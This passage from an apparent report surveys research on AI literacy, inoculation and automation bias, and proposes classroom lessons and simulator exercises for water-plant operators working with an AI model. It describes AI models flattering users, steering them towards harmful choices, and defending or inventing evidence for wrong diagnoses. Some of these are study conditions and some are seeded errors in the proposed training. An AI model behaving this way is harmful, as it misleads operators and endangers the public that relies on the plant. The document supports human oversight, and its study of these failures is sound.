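A shorter lesson, a text that took about four minutes to read, did worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read either this text or a shorter, general introduction. The lesson explained how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

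Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rejected 37% of the correct recommendations, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. On average, they misjudged the advice on 3.4 of the eight puzzles, while the other group misjudged it on 3.0. Even so, they felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it.

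The experiment had too few students to rule out a useful reduction in over-reliance. Its design may also exaggerate the harm. Students who declined ChatGPT's recommendation had to choose from the four other answers. A student who declined a correct answer in order to check it could not return to it, so the experiment may have counted some careful checking as under-reliance. An operator, by contrast, can draw a sample to check the assistant's advice and still follow it afterwards.

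Students who took longer over their decisions accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to teach operators what to check instead of just telling them to slow down.

Practice may help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils first heard how language models produce text and why they fail. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information.

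Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% among pupils who had not. When they accepted an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other pupils. They accepted complete prompts about as often as the others, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. But they were not significantly better overall at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, and their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

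These results compare 76 pupils who attended the workshop with 40 who did not. The timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. The workshop did not teach pupils to recognize sycophancy or check facts against outside sources, the two skills an operator needs most.

| Lesson | Length | Practice | Time before test | Outcome |
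|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic (Fan and colleagues) | About 15 minutes | Choosing outputs as a model in training | None | Fewer people persuaded, for good and bad purposes |
| Text on ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | About 4 minutes | None | None | No clear change in wrong advice accepted, more correct advice rejected |
| School workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 2 hours | Testing and revising prompts in groups | Two days | More follow-up questions, slightly better scores |

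The three studies measured different things in different people, so they don't establish that longer lessons with more practice work better. Puppart and Aru also cite a counterexample, an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The best reason to include practice is that the workshop changed what pupils did two days later, while the evidence for reading alone is inconsistent.

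### Trained professionals can still follow wrong advice

Operators are experienced adults, and a utility could give them far more than two hours of training. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

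Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

The trial shows that trained professionals remain vulnerable. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done just as badly, or much worse. There was also no group without AI, so the gap may reflect both doctors who followed wrong advice and doctors who ignored it but missed the help that the comparison group received.

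Even experienced professionals can be misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the later ones.

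Sources can make wrong advice more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions first alone and then with a language model's help. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, compared with 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, compared with 92%). The physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have seen support because they already believed the answer. Still, a course that teaches operators to ask for a source should also teach them that a real source can accompany a wrong conclusion.

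### Inoculation, from McGuire to chatbots

Inoculation theory offers a different way to build resistance. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, traces it to the psychologist William McGuire, who proposed in 1961 that people could become resistant to persuasion much as a vaccine makes them resistant to disease. They first need to feel a threat by recognising that their position is open to attack. They then see a weakened counterargument and work out, or learn, how to answer it. McGuire found that this protected people better than giving them more reasons for what they already believed.

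More recently, researchers have applied the idea to misinformation, often calling it *prebunking*. *Citizens Versus the Internet* explains that debunking refutes a false claim after people have seen it, whereas inoculation comes beforehand and aims to teach skills that work across many topics. For example, each short video in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* warns of a manipulation technique, explains what is wrong with it and then gives a harmless, funny example, such as an incoherent argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers chose fictional, non-political examples so that viewers would not become defensive.

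Inoculation can take forms other than video. Trecek-King and Cook (2023), in *Combining different inoculation types to increase student engagement and build resilience*, distinguish passive, active and experiential forms for the classroom. In the passive form, students only receive the message. Players of *Bad News*, a game Komissarov describes, take a more active part by producing misinformation themselves.

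Komissarov proposes inoculating people against AI that flatters them or sounds more authoritative than it should. Learners would encounter AI failures in manageable doses and decide whether to accept each output, verify it or escalate it to a human expert. Komissarov argues that a student who has been fooled by an invented fact is better protected than one who has only heard that it happens. In one of Komissarov's courses, an AI praised a student's statistical method and missed a basic error that a classmate spotted at once. After that, the student routinely asked the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

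This is an anecdote from a course without a control group, and Komissarov presents the proposal as untested. The analogy is also imperfect, because McGuire's method protects a belief that someone already holds, while an operator looking at a rising turbidity reading has to decide case by case whether the assistant is right. Komissarov acknowledges that building this skill is a different task.

### Spotting manipulation and judging truth

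Inoculation would be of little use in a control room if it only made people more suspicious. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a dispute over whether it does. Two studies found that inoculated people became more sceptical of both true and false news, and no better at telling them apart. Supporters of inoculation then analysed 33 of their own experiments together.

That analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), covers 37,025 participants. It separates people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news from their general readiness to call news unreliable. Games and videos both improved that ability without changing the general readiness. This is the best evidence that inoculation can teach discernment, and the large sample strengthens it. But supporters of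 the method ran the experiments, and they tested people on news items, which can't respond to the reader as a conversational AI can.

Recognising manipulation may also not help people decide what is true. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The researchers used headlines based on real news stories, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. Inoculation made people better at recognising the manipulation, but it helped them tell true headlines from false ones only when combined with an *accuracy prompt*, a reminder to think about whether a claim is true.

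This makes sense because a headline can be worded manipulatively or soberly whether or not it is true. Similarly, an assistant may flatter an operator while correctly diagnosing a faulty sensor, or give a wrong diagnosis in dry technical language. An operator who has learned only to spot flattery will wrongly reject the first diagnosis and accept the second.

Inoculation may also work less well when people have other things to look at. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, which covers several studies with 3,881 participants, a lesson on emotional language did not reduce engagement with emotional posts in a realistic feed. The lesson also failed when emotionally manipulative posts appeared among posts that used other techniques. A control room is more like a crowded feed than a list of headlines rated one by one.

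All of this evidence concerns static media. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation before live conversations with an AI. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot set up to flatter them, favour certain brands, claim human experiences, slip in unrequested topics and encourage harmful choices. Before the conversations, one group of 30 read a briefing on these five tactics, and another 30 read it and also wrote an example of their own.

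The two briefed groups followed the chatbot's steering 60% and 59% of the time, so writing an example made no visible difference. People who had no briefing followed it 72% of the time. With so few people, neither briefed group differed significantly from the unbriefed group (*p* = .073 for each), but a benefit of that size would be useful, and a larger trial might confirm it.

Across the whole experiment, which also tested alerts during the chat, 80% of participants never used the button for flagging manipulative messages. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages but accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them. Some of these suggestions may have been good, so accepting them was not necessarily a mistake. The low rate of flagging is still a concern for the water plant, because it means people rarely recognize flattery as manipulation, even when they can report it with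 one click.

### A lesson plan for the water plant

No one has tested a course like this on operators, so the following plan combines the best-supported parts. The first five parts take about two hours, as the school workshop did, but how that time is divided among them is a guess.

| Part | What operators do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge first (15 minutes) | Choose to accept, verify or escalate six of the assistant's past answers, then learn which were wrong | Gives a starting point for comparison, and lets people discover their own mistakes in private |
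| 2. Train the model (20 minutes) | Play the three training stages with entries from the plant's logs | Explains why fluent, agreeable answers can be wrong |
| 3. Argue the wrong side (20 minutes) | Build a case for a wrong diagnosis using only true records, then take it apart | Provides a weakened dose of one-sided evidence |
| 4. Separate tone from truth (40 minutes) | Judge a mixture of right and wrong advice, and name the measurement that would settle each case | Adds the accuracy prompt that inoculation seems to need |
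| 5. Know this assistant (25 minutes) | Go through the plant's own test results, including tasks the assistant does well | Reduces the risk of rejecting everything |
| 6. New cases (20 minutes, at least two days later) | Judge fresh examples without help | Tests whether the skill extends beyond the examples from the lesson |

In part 2, the instructor might show the start of a log entry, "Turbidity rising after filter 4, probable cause:", and ask operators to predict the next words from a stack of old entries. If most of the old entries give a sensor fault as the cause, the operators will predict the same without looking at the filter. They then choose between two answers to a colleague who suspects the sensor, one that agrees and one that asks for a sample. If most prefer the one that agrees, they have seen how training on people's preferences can produce sycophancy. This part should stay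 short, because in the LLMimic experiment feeling more literate about AI did not predict resistance.

In Part 3, the operator does what a sycophantic assistant does. If the filter was failing, for example, the operator tries to convince a colleague that the sensor was at fault, quoting only genuine maintenance records. Most plants will have enough records of drifting sensors to make this easy. The colleague then says what the argument left out. The exercise is meant to teach operators that they can't detect a selective argument by checking whether each statement is true. In the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, writing an example added no visible benefit, so the plant should drop this part first if time runs short.

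Part 4 gets the most time because it practises the actual decision. Tone must not give away the answer, so operators see all four combinations:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | "Great instinct about the filter. The trend backs you up, so let's take it out of service." | "You know this sensor better than anyone. It drifted in April, so I'd keep the filter running." |
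| Plain | "Probable cause: particles passing through filter 4. Take it out of service." | "Probable cause: sensor drift. See maintenance record, 14 April." |

For each message, the operator answers two questions separately: "What in this message might be swaying me?" and "What measurement would show whether it is right?" The instructor then reveals the result of the hand-drawn sample. The plain but wrong message deserves particular attention because its maintenance record is genuine but doesn't show the filter's condition today. Equal numbers of right and wrong messages are convenient for teaching, but if the plant's tests show that the real assistant is right more than half the time, the instructor should say so.

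Part 5 follows Puppart and Aru's recommendation that future lessons present a model's strengths as well as its weaknesses. If the assistant summarises alarm lists reliably but diagnoses sensors badly, operators should be told both, with figures for each.

The instructor should also look at each person's results, not only the class average. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some chatbot users always checked answers and others never did. A class that verifies half of the answers may therefore be a mix of operators who check everything and operators who check nothing. Those who check everything need help choosing what to check, and those who check nothing need to see the errors they miss. The study also found that a warm chatbot increased agreement with wrong answers, which is a reason to keep the persuasive messages in part 4 friendly as well as forceful.

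### Signs that operators learned only the vocabulary

After the course, operators may talk fluently about hallucination and sycophancy but make the same decisions as before. Asking them what they thought of the course will not reveal this. People's ratings of their own knowledge did not predict their behaviour in the studies by Fan and colleagues and by Clerc and colleagues, and high ratings may even indicate overconfidence. In research described in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, people who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by a larger margin.

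One sign is an operator who can define sycophancy but still types leading questions to the assistant, such as "Is that sensor acting up again?" Another is an operator who rejects advice because "it's flattering me" but cannot name a measurement that would show whether the advice is wrong. In part 4, this second operator will tend to reject the persuasive messages and accept the plain ones, and so get half of each column wrong.

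Comparing parts 1 and 6 can reveal a third problem, indiscriminate suspicion, where an operator accepts fewer wrong answers than before but has cut back just as much on correct ones. Six answers are too few to judge one person by, so the instructor should use them to start a conversation and pool the results of several crews before changing the course. Verifying a correct answer is not a mistake if the check was worth the time and the operator then acted on the result.

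## Practising on AI failures in the simulator

Operators in a classroom have nothing to do but judge the advice, and they know some of it is wrong. On shift, a wrong recommendation may follow weeks of good ones and arrive while the operator has other alarms to handle. A simulator can recreate some of these conditions. The training evidence closest to control-room work comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated process with an automated aid that occasionally failed. Most participants were students, and the aids displayed short messages and could not hold a conversation.

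### A spacecraft's air supply and a fallible aid

Psychologists in Berlin ran a series of these experiments on AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then appears, and an aid called AFIRA displays a diagnosis. The operator can order the repair that fits the diagnosis, or first check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, and disappears after ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a symbol that appears at random.

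In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced a way to measure complacency from a person's clicks. They worked out which readings the person would need to verify each diagnosis, then recorded what share of those readings the person opened before ordering a repair.

Their experiment had 24 participants. Some saw AFIRA give false diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that the aid might fail. In the later test, the first group checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. When AFIRA eventually gave a false diagnosis in the test, 21% of participants followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Most of them had checked less throughout the test.

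Since 21% of 24 is only five people, the experiment is better evidence that practice changes checking than that it prevents wrong repairs.

### Trust recovers, but people keep checking

A larger experiment by Manzey and colleagues fills part of that gap. They warned 88 engineering students that AFIRA was not perfectly reliable and told them always to cross-check it. Half the students then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All of them received one later, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

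Nine of the 44 students who had not seen AFIRA fail before followed the false diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Everyone had received the same warning, so the difference reflects the added effect of experiencing a single failure.

The early failure also sharply reduced trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the failure kept checking as their trust returned, opening 97% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92% for the others. They took no measurably longer to decide. A plant would similarly want operators who are willing to use the assistant and still check it.

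However, the longest sessions lasted two hours, so the experiment cannot show whether the habit lasts through months of good advice. AutoCAMS also gave unusually clear feedback, since the alarm stayed red if someone ordered the wrong repair. By contrast, an operator who wrongly keeps a filter in service on an assistant's advice may never find out, and may even trust the assistant more because nothing seemed to go wrong.

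### Practice with one failure may not help with another

A diagnostic aid can also fail by missing a fault. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students on the AutoCAMS simulator for an hour. For half of them, the aid, AFIRA, failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The first time AFIRA missed a fault in the later test, 18% of these students overlooked it too, compared with 80% of those who had only been told that failures might occur.

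At the end of the test, AFIRA gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. The students who had practised on missed faults did no better than the others. They had learned to watch the readings when there was no alarm, but not to check the diagnosis when there was an alarm. In the earlier study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, by contrast, false diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch more closely between alarms.

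The groups were tiny, so the percentages are rough, but the two studies support each other. A water-plant operator who has practised only on wrong diagnoses may still overlook a failing filter that the assistant leaves out of its summary.

The untrained students learned quickly after AFIRA first missed a fault. They overlooked the second fault it missed only 22% of the time, almost the same rate as the trained group. Much of the benefit of the training was therefore that students experienced their first AFIRA failure during practice.

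In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), participants ran a simulated process with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer reduced the accuracy of their diagnoses much more, which is a reason to spend more practice time on wrong advice than on absent advice. A likely reason for the difference is that people who notice the advice has gone know they have to work out the answer themselves. Operators get no such cue when an aid silently misses a fault, so they still need to practise those cases.

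### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Checking more readings does not always stop operators from following a false diagnosis. In another AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with some version of AFIRA and 14 worked without it. When AFIRA gave its first false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 followed it, while 13 of the 14 working without AFIRA diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the readings they needed to tell that AFIRA was wrong.

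Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the false diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. Four had opened all of them but could not recall them correctly, and three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the false diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only one knew that the readings contradicted AFIRA's diagnosis and followed it anyway.

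Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers. When describing their decisions, they sometimes "remembered" expected cues that had not been there.

A drill that rewards operators for opening the right screens could therefore teach them to do so without thinking about what the screens show. Having operators predict the reading before they look at it might help, though these experiments did not test this. For example, an operator might say that the hand-drawn sample should be cloudy if the filter is failing and clear if the sensor is faulty. After saying this aloud, the operator will find it harder to glance at a cloudy sample and carry on.

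The students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They opened 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough to check a diagnosis, but completed only 91% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system. The group whose AFIRA carried out repairs by itself skipped the most. At the water plant, the laborious step is drawing a sample by hand. If the simulator gives the sample's result at a click, operators will not practise the step they are most likely to skip on shift.

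### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also found that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that "simple practice" does not overcome it. Their conclusion about training is surprising at first, because Manzey had taken part in the experiments in which training helped.

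The 2010 review and these experiments conflict less than they seem to. None of the experiments eliminated automation bias, and two of 44 students followed the false diagnosis even after an early failure. Simple practice also differs from practice on failures, because someone who spends more hours with an aid that works has more reason to stop checking it. Manzey and colleagues cited the review in 2012 when they recommended that operator training include experience of failures. Training therefore does not make people immune, as the review concluded, but it does have some effect.

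Instructions have also had mixed results. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students flew simulated flights with an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid told them to respond wrongly to six events and failed to announce six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always right. Skitka's team gave each student one of three briefings.

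| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the gauges | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people over-rely on such aids and make two typical errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. It cut the number of wrong instructions people followed by about a third, but they still followed 43% of those they received. Neither ordering people to check nor displaying "Verify" with every instruction reliably helped. No briefing reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed.

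This fits the evidence on warnings, where describing how an AI misleads people tended to work better than a general caution. It also supports Parasuraman and Manzey on prevention while contradicting the idea that instructions are useless.

Low trust did little to protect people from the aid's errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, people estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, though they were actually right 94% of the time. People still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

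### A second operator and a sense of responsibility

Many control rooms have more than one person on shift, and managers may expect one operator to catch what another misses. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in a journal, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students flying alone. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems as well as watch gauges, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties. A related simulation with professional pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

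One possible explanation is social loafing, people's tendency to put in less effort when they share a task. Another is that both people saw the same advice on the same screen. A second operator at the water plant might help more by doing a different job, such as testing the sample before hearing the assistant's diagnosis, though the crew experiments did not examine this.

Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Skitka found a similar correlation among students. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions.

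Having each operator make the decision in the simulator and then explain it may work better than a memo reminding operators that they are responsible, which will probably have little effect. It is unknown whether the exercise creates a lasting sense of responsibility.

### Patriot and Aegis

Experiments lasting a few hours cannot show how years of training and routine affect operators. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles and can fire automatically unless someone intervenes, but the two services use them very differently.

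The Army made automatic engagement the default mode for its Patriot missile system because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said Patriot training emphasised rote drills over judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft as enemy targets, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in automatic mode and fired only after a person approved the shot.

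The Navy favours human decisions. Several sailors help identify an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But in 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack. This under-reliance on Aegis was far deadlier than the over-reliance in Iraq.

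These few incidents, from different wars, cannot show which approach is safer. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the shootdown, so it may reflect lessons from the disaster rather than the training the *Vincennes* crew received.

The comparison still offers two lessons for a plant. First, if operators spend their simulator hours approving correct recommendations as fast as possible, they are practising approval, and a rule that a human must confirm each action will then add little protection. Second, operators who doubt a machine still need to know what to do next, so they should also practise the default in the plant's protocol. Under the same Navy manual, crews who were short of time and could not get the right identification signal had to assume that the aircraft was an enemy.

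### When the aid talks back

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained professional operators, whether in nuclear power, electricity grids, process control or air traffic control, to resist persuasion by an AI assistant. The closest evidence on professionals using a language model comes from the trial described earlier, in which AI-trained doctors made worse diagnoses when some of ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Using failure practice to prepare operators for a conversational assistant therefore means extrapolating from aids like AFIRA, which differ from such an assistant in ways that probably matter.

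AFIRA could not argue for its diagnosis, so when a student noticed a reading that contradicted it, nothing on the screen explained the contradiction away. Only one of the 11 students questioned had knowingly sided with AFIRA against the evidence. A conversational assistant can give the operator a reason to dismiss the evidence. If the sample comes back cloudy, the assistant might suggest, sometimes correctly, that the operator stirred up sediment in the tap. The flood-barrier experiment, in which an AI's arguments turned many people against expert advice, suggests that the exercise should continue after the operator has checked, to see whether they still accept the result after discussing it with the assistant.

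A chat assistant can also apologise for a mistake, thank the operator for catching it and promise to be more careful about sensors. This might restore trust faster than in the case of AFIRA, where trust recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. But an apology is not evidence that the next diagnosis will be better, and the assistant may not retain the correction in its next conversation. In the AutoCAMS experiment, people kept checking after their trust had recovered, but it is unknown whether they would do so after an apology.

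Finally, AFIRA gave everyone the same wrong diagnosis, but a language model's answer depends on the question. If an instructor wants the model to wrongly diagnose a sensor fault, it may give one operator the right answer and another an unplanned mistake. The exercise needs a controlled version of the assistant with hidden instructions for each event, like the agents that Sabour and colleagues instructed to steer people towards harmful options. The instructor should test each event several times with different questions before using it.

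### A simulator exercise for the water plant

The following exercise is an untested proposal. It has three sessions, each with an hour for ten events and half an hour for a debrief. The pace matches the AutoCAMS training, in which students dealt with ten faults in an hour. The interval of about two weeks between sessions is a guess.

Across the 30 events, the instructor inserts five *seeded errors*, deliberate mistakes that test whether the operator catches them. The errors vary in kind because practice with one kind may not protect against another. Plants can also use seeded errors as a test during live operations.

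| Session | Seeded error | Manner | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After seven correct answers, the assistant blames the sensor when the filter is failing | Plain, like an alarm entry | A sample drawn by hand |
| 2 | It leaves a rising turbidity reading out of its alarm summary | Plain | The original alarm list |
| 2 | A handover note wrongly suspects the sensor, and the assistant agrees if the operator mentions this | Warm, with genuine maintenance records | A neutral question, then a sample |
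| 3 | It apologises for an earlier mistake, makes another and defends it | Warm, with a reason to doubt the sample | A second sample, with the filter out of service meanwhile |
| 3 | It supports a wrong diagnosis with an invented reading from another meter | Plain | The meter itself |

As in the classroom lesson, operators must not be able to tell from the assistant's manner when it is wrong. For example, the assistant could be warm in 12 events, with 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and plain in 18, with 15 right and 3 wrong, so that one answer in six is wrong in either manner. Apologies and arguments must not reveal errors either, so in some events the assistant should apologise and then be right, or defend a correct diagnosis against an operator who doubts it. Otherwise, operators will learn to treat arguing as a sign that the assistant is wrong.

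Operators should know that some of the AI's answers may be wrong, but not how many or when. They also need other work, such as minor alarms and log entries, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when tasks compete for attention. One interruption could be a call from someone posing as the shift supervisor, so that operators practise calling back. When they ask for a sample, they should walk to the tap or wait as long as the walk and the test would take.

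Adding more errors would give operators more practice but could also teach them to distrust everything. Suppose a fault has two possible causes. Working alone, the operator identifies the right one 80% of the time and the real assistant does so 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is:

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 83%

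If the simulated assistant is right only half the time, it is right in only 20% of its disagreements with operators. Operators who trained with it would learn to trust their own judgment in any disagreement, which would be sensible in the simulator. On shift, when they had no time to check, this habit would make them wrong in about five disagreements out of six.

Even one error in six is too many in this respect, since it lowers the figure to 56%. But at the real assistant's rate of one error in 20, operators would need 100 events to meet five errors. A reasonable compromise is to seed few errors and, at the end of every session, tell operators that the simulator exaggerates how often the assistant fails and give them the error rate from the plant's own tests. The AutoCAMS results are encouraging because a single failure kept checking high through 20 correct diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues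 do not report whether that failure also made students reject correct diagnoses, so the instructor should watch for this.

The debrief has to give operators the feedback they often don't get in a real plant. For each seeded error, the instructor shows what happened to the water after the operator's decision. Before seeing any records, the operator writes down which readings they looked at and what the values were. The instructor then compares these notes with the simulator's log, because people can sincerely remember readings they never saw.

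The comparison shows what to practise next. An operator who never drew the sample may need a shorter route to the tap or a clearer rule about when to use it. One who drew the sample but misread the result might benefit from predicting the result aloud. If an operator saw that the sample was cloudy but accepted the assistant's reason for dismissing it, the operator and instructor should find the sentence that changed the operator's mind and work out what measurement would have tested that claim.

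The instructor should spend as long on a few of the assistant's correct answers as on its mistakes. An operator who rejected a correct answer because the assistant was friendly, or because it had been wrong ten minutes earlier, needs to see the consequences, such as a working filter left out of service while the town was short of water.

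## Changing the procedure and the screen as well as the person

Operators have to remember and apply their training on every shift, whereas a change to the procedure or the screen applies to whoever is at the desk, including someone who slept badly or missed the course. The water plant could hide the assistant's diagnosis until the operator has recorded one, install a meter that is not connected to the assistant, bring in a second person, or remove the assistant's humanlike features. Researchers have also built software that warns people during a conversation that a chatbot is manipulating them. The experiments on these measures used online volunteers and clinicians, not plant operators.

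### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means adding steps that make people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such steps to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Recording one's own judgment first, as "Think First, Verify Always" recommends, is one such step, because it gives people an answer to compare with the AI's.

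The best-known experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, but in a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

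When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% across the three forcing designs. That is a useful reduction, but people who worked without any AI found the right ingredient on the same questions 49% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs.

Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy over all the questions (57% correct, compared with 56%). It helped when the AI was wrong, but the published figures imply that it lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right. If the AI erred once in 20 answers instead of once in four, the same effects would lower overall accuracy. A plant might still use forcing for the few decisions where a wrong answer is dangerous.

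Later results are no more encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about psychiatric patients. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians who used an AI as a first opinion scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who used it as a second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians were often mistaken in keeping their own first view.

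Over-reliance can also remain common when people decide first. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues with logic questions and jars, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and people still often followed bad advice. Besides the disclaimer discussed earlier, the researchers tested two changes to the advice. One highlighted in red the words the model had been least certain of generating. The other gave the reasoning but left out the answer, so that people had to work it out.

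| Task and form of advice | Followed advice that would have helped | Resisted advice that would not have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Logic, uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Logic, answer left out | 58% | 63% |
| Jars, ordinary advice | 91% | 15% |
| Jars, uncertain words highlighted | 93% | 23% |
| Jars, answer left out | 67% | 43% |

The jar figures count any move towards the advice as using it. Leaving out the answer made people resist bad advice more on both tasks, but on the jars it also cut their use of good advice by 24 points. People spent nearly twice as long on advice without the answer as on ordinary advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Highlighting also reduced the use of good advice on the jars, from 47% to 30%, if only near-complete adoption is counted. Neither change significantly improved people's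 ability to tell good advice from bad. Bo and colleagues had no group that saw the advice straight away, so their experiment cannot show how much deciding first had already helped.

Dividing a problem into parts can also keep a person's judgment independent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right, but brought no clear gain when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this difference. At the water plant, one such part would be "Are the other filters steady?", which an operator can answer from the trends alone.

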